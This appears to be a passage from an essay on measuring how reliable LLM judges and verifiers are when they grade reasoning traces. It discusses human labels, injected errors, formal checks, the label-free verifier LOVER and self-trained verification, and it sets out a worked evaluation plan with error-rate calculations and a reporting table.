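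The best reply to the charge of circularity is to measure the judge's error rates against human labels. Suppose 80 percent of traces are sound, and the labels show that the judge approves 95 percent of sound traces and rejects 60 percent of unsound ones. When it approves a trace, the probability that the trace is sound rises from 0.80 to 0.76/(0.76 + 0.08), or about 0.90. The human labels justify this increase, so we don't have to assume that the judge is reliable.

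This reply fits Romanchuk and Bondar's definition, under which new observations or externally established rules can strengthen a claim's justification. The labelled sample provides the observations, and probability theory provides the rule. An evaluator who treats a verdict as a measurement with a known error rate has also dropped the second assumption, so the theorem no longer applies. The proof therefore doesn't show that calibration can't help.

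The proof also treats two language models as the same process because they produce the same type of claim, but they may make different mistakes. In the example above, approval from a second judge with the same error rates raises the probability to 0.96 if the judges' errors are independent, but leaves it at 0.90 if they make exactly the same errors. Adding judges can average out individual errors, but not shared ones.

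The second assumption is often realistic. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing systems treat judges' outputs as the truth or adjust them with rules of thumb. The reply also depends on having labels that don't share the judge's mistakes. If the human graders and the judge both trust a wrong reference answer, the judge's measured reliability will be too high. If nobody can label the traces, the judge's error rates are unknown and the objection is much harder to answer.

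### What outside evidence adds, and where it runs out

| Evidence | What it adds | Main cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | verdicts that don't come from a model | expert time | experts can be biased or unable to follow the trace |
| Injected errors | flaws whose location is known | some computing, plus checks that each change is really an error | solvers' own errors may be different or harder to spot |
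| Computed checks | results from calculation or proof | translating steps into code or logic | premises, plans and subjects that nobody has formalised |

A small human check can reveal a problem, but it can't establish reliability precisely. In *Solver to System* (2026), models explained why a simulation program was faulty, and a judge assessed their explanations. An expert reviewed 20 explanations without seeing the judge's verdicts and disagreed with the judge in two cases about whether the explanation contained an incorrect claim. Agreement on 18 of 20 is compatible with a true agreement rate of about 70 to 97 percent.

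Judges can't save evaluators much labeling when the solver is as capable as the judge. Kohli reports that Dorner and colleagues proved in 2025 that no correction method can then reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. Human labels are also flawed, and *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) warns that judges trained on them inherit their biases.

If the solver is more capable than its human graders, human labels become unreliable. A judge's error rates on easier problems may not apply either, because judges often miss more of a stronger solver's errors. Evaluators also can't safely rely on the judge alone. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* questions whether a model that can't tell if an answer is right can reliably judge the reasoning behind it.

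Injected errors can remain useful even when nobody can assess the rest of the trace. If a program changes 5! = 120 to 5! = 121, that step is known to be wrong. But the test can't measure false alarms if nobody knows whether the original trace was sound. Errors that are easy to inject may also be easy to catch. In *C²-Faith*, the judge o4-mini tended to catch altered steps that contained concrete mathematical expressions and to miss those with procedural words such as "let" or "cancel".

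Computed checks depend least on the graders' ability. Lean can check a proof that no person could have found, though people must still be able to confirm what the theorem says.

### Training verifiers without human or stronger-model feedback

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs*, train a verifier called LOVER without any correctness labels. They add "This is a true answer" to one copy of a solution and "This is a false answer" to another. A small network reads the language model's internal state for each copy and estimates the probability that the added statement is correct. Its training enforces three rules:

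- Exactly one of the two statements about a solution is correct.
- Solutions with the same final answer get the same score.
- Exactly one of the different final answers is right.

When LOVER chose among several solutions, it was 3.3 points more accurate on average than a majority vote. It reached about 95 percent of the performance of the same network trained with correct labels.

LOVER is useful for choosing answers, but its second rule makes it unsuitable for evaluating reasoning. In the problem about Beth's cookies, the sound trace in output A and the nonsensical one in output B both end in 6, so training pushes their scores closer together. The third rule also assumes that at least one solution is right. If all of them are wrong, LOVER still learns to favor one of them. Consistency can't reveal a mistake shared by all of a model's beliefs. The researchers needed reference answers to measure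 how well the method worked.

Wu and Raghunathan use more outside information. A model can find errors more easily when it has a reference solution, and their method, self-trained verification, uses this. One copy of the model gets the reference solution and writes feedback on an attempt. A second copy, without the reference, is trained to give similar feedback and is also rewarded when its verdict matches the correctness of the final answer.

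The test used mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B solved occasionally, but less than a fifth of the time. After repeated revisions, the model's accuracy was 27.4 percent with the trained verifier and 20.6 percent with an untrained one. On the hardest science questions, the trained verifier raised accuracy from 1.5 to 21.0 percent.

Someone had to provide the reference solutions, although no person graded the feedback and no stronger model wrote it. The method makes good use of these solutions but still depends on them as outside evidence. A trained verifier might generalise to problems that nobody has solved, but testing that would also require outside evidence.

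Wu and Raghunathan also avoid one form of circularity when they train the solver. The verifier gives the solver feedback, but the solver's reward depends on whether its final answer matches the reference. On the same group of problems, the solver's first-attempt accuracy without the verifier rose from 36.7 to 47.7 percent. This is good evidence that the solver got better at reaching correct answers, though it doesn't show whether its steps or the verifier's criticisms were sound.

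*Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) uses a small set of reference answers to train a verifier, which then selects traces on unlabelled problems for training the solver. If the verifier misses a certain kind of error, the solver may learn from traces that contain it. Evaluating the solver with the same verifier would not reveal this.

### A worked evaluation plan

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a solver reaches the right answer through sound reasoning. In this invented example, the solver correctly answers 400 of the test's 500 mathematics and science problems.

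1. **Define a flaw in advance.** The instructions should cover omitted steps, harmless slips and false starts that the solver later corrects.
2. **Choose an outside judge.** It should come from a different model family and have had no part in training the solver. Without the solver's name or the reference answer, it grades the 400 traces with right answers. It accepts 340 and rejects 60.
3. **Have experts label a sample.** Without seeing the verdicts, they check 100 randomly chosen accepted traces and all 60 rejected ones. They find that 90 of the accepted traces and 24 of the rejected ones are sound.
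4. **Estimate the total.** The number of sound traces is about 340 × 0.90 + 24 = 330, or 66 percent of the 500 problems.
5. **Test the judge with known errors.** The evaluator injects errors of several types into traces that the experts found sound, and checks that each change really makes the trace wrong.
6. **Compute what can be computed.** A program checks the arithmetic and any steps it can handle reliably.
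7. **Repeat for every solver.** The judge may be more lenient with one than with another.

The judge's own score would have been 340/500 = 68 percent. This is close to the estimate of 66 percent because the judge accepted about 34 flawed traces and rejected 24 sound ones, and these errors mostly cancelled out. It accepted about 306 of 330 sound traces (TPR = 0.93) but rejected only 36 of 70 flawed ones (TNR = 0.51).

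The 95 percent margin of error for the estimate is about 3.4 points. It would have been about 3.6 if the experts had labelled 160 randomly chosen traces without a judge. The judge therefore hardly improves precision, but it helps the experts find 46 flawed traces instead of about 28. That gives the evaluator more evidence about the kinds of mistakes the solver makes.

The published results should include:

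| What to report | Value or detail in this example |
|---|---|
| Answer accuracy, which needs no judge | 80% |
| The judge's uncorrected score | 68% |
| The estimate based on expert labels, with its margin of error | 66%, ± 3.4 points |
| The judge's TPR and TNR for traces with right answers, separately for each solver | 0.93 and 0.51 |
| Agreement between experts before they discuss their verdicts | two experts label the same subset |
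| How often the judge accepts each type of injected error, and the unaltered traces | one rate per type |
| How much of each trace the checker covers | share of steps, with translation failures |
| Errors shared with a second judge | share of the labelled flawed traces that both accept |
| Every model that wrote, altered or labelled test material | name, version and task |
| Prompts, token limits and unfinished verdicts | the same limits for every solver |

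*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of methods for making web content more prominent in AI-generated answers, recommends several of the same precautions, such as using at least one measure that doesn't depend on a judge. An evaluator who uses a projector or reader should also report its no-trace baseline. If the verifier helped train the solver, the evaluator should repeat the test with a verifier that didn't and publish both scores.
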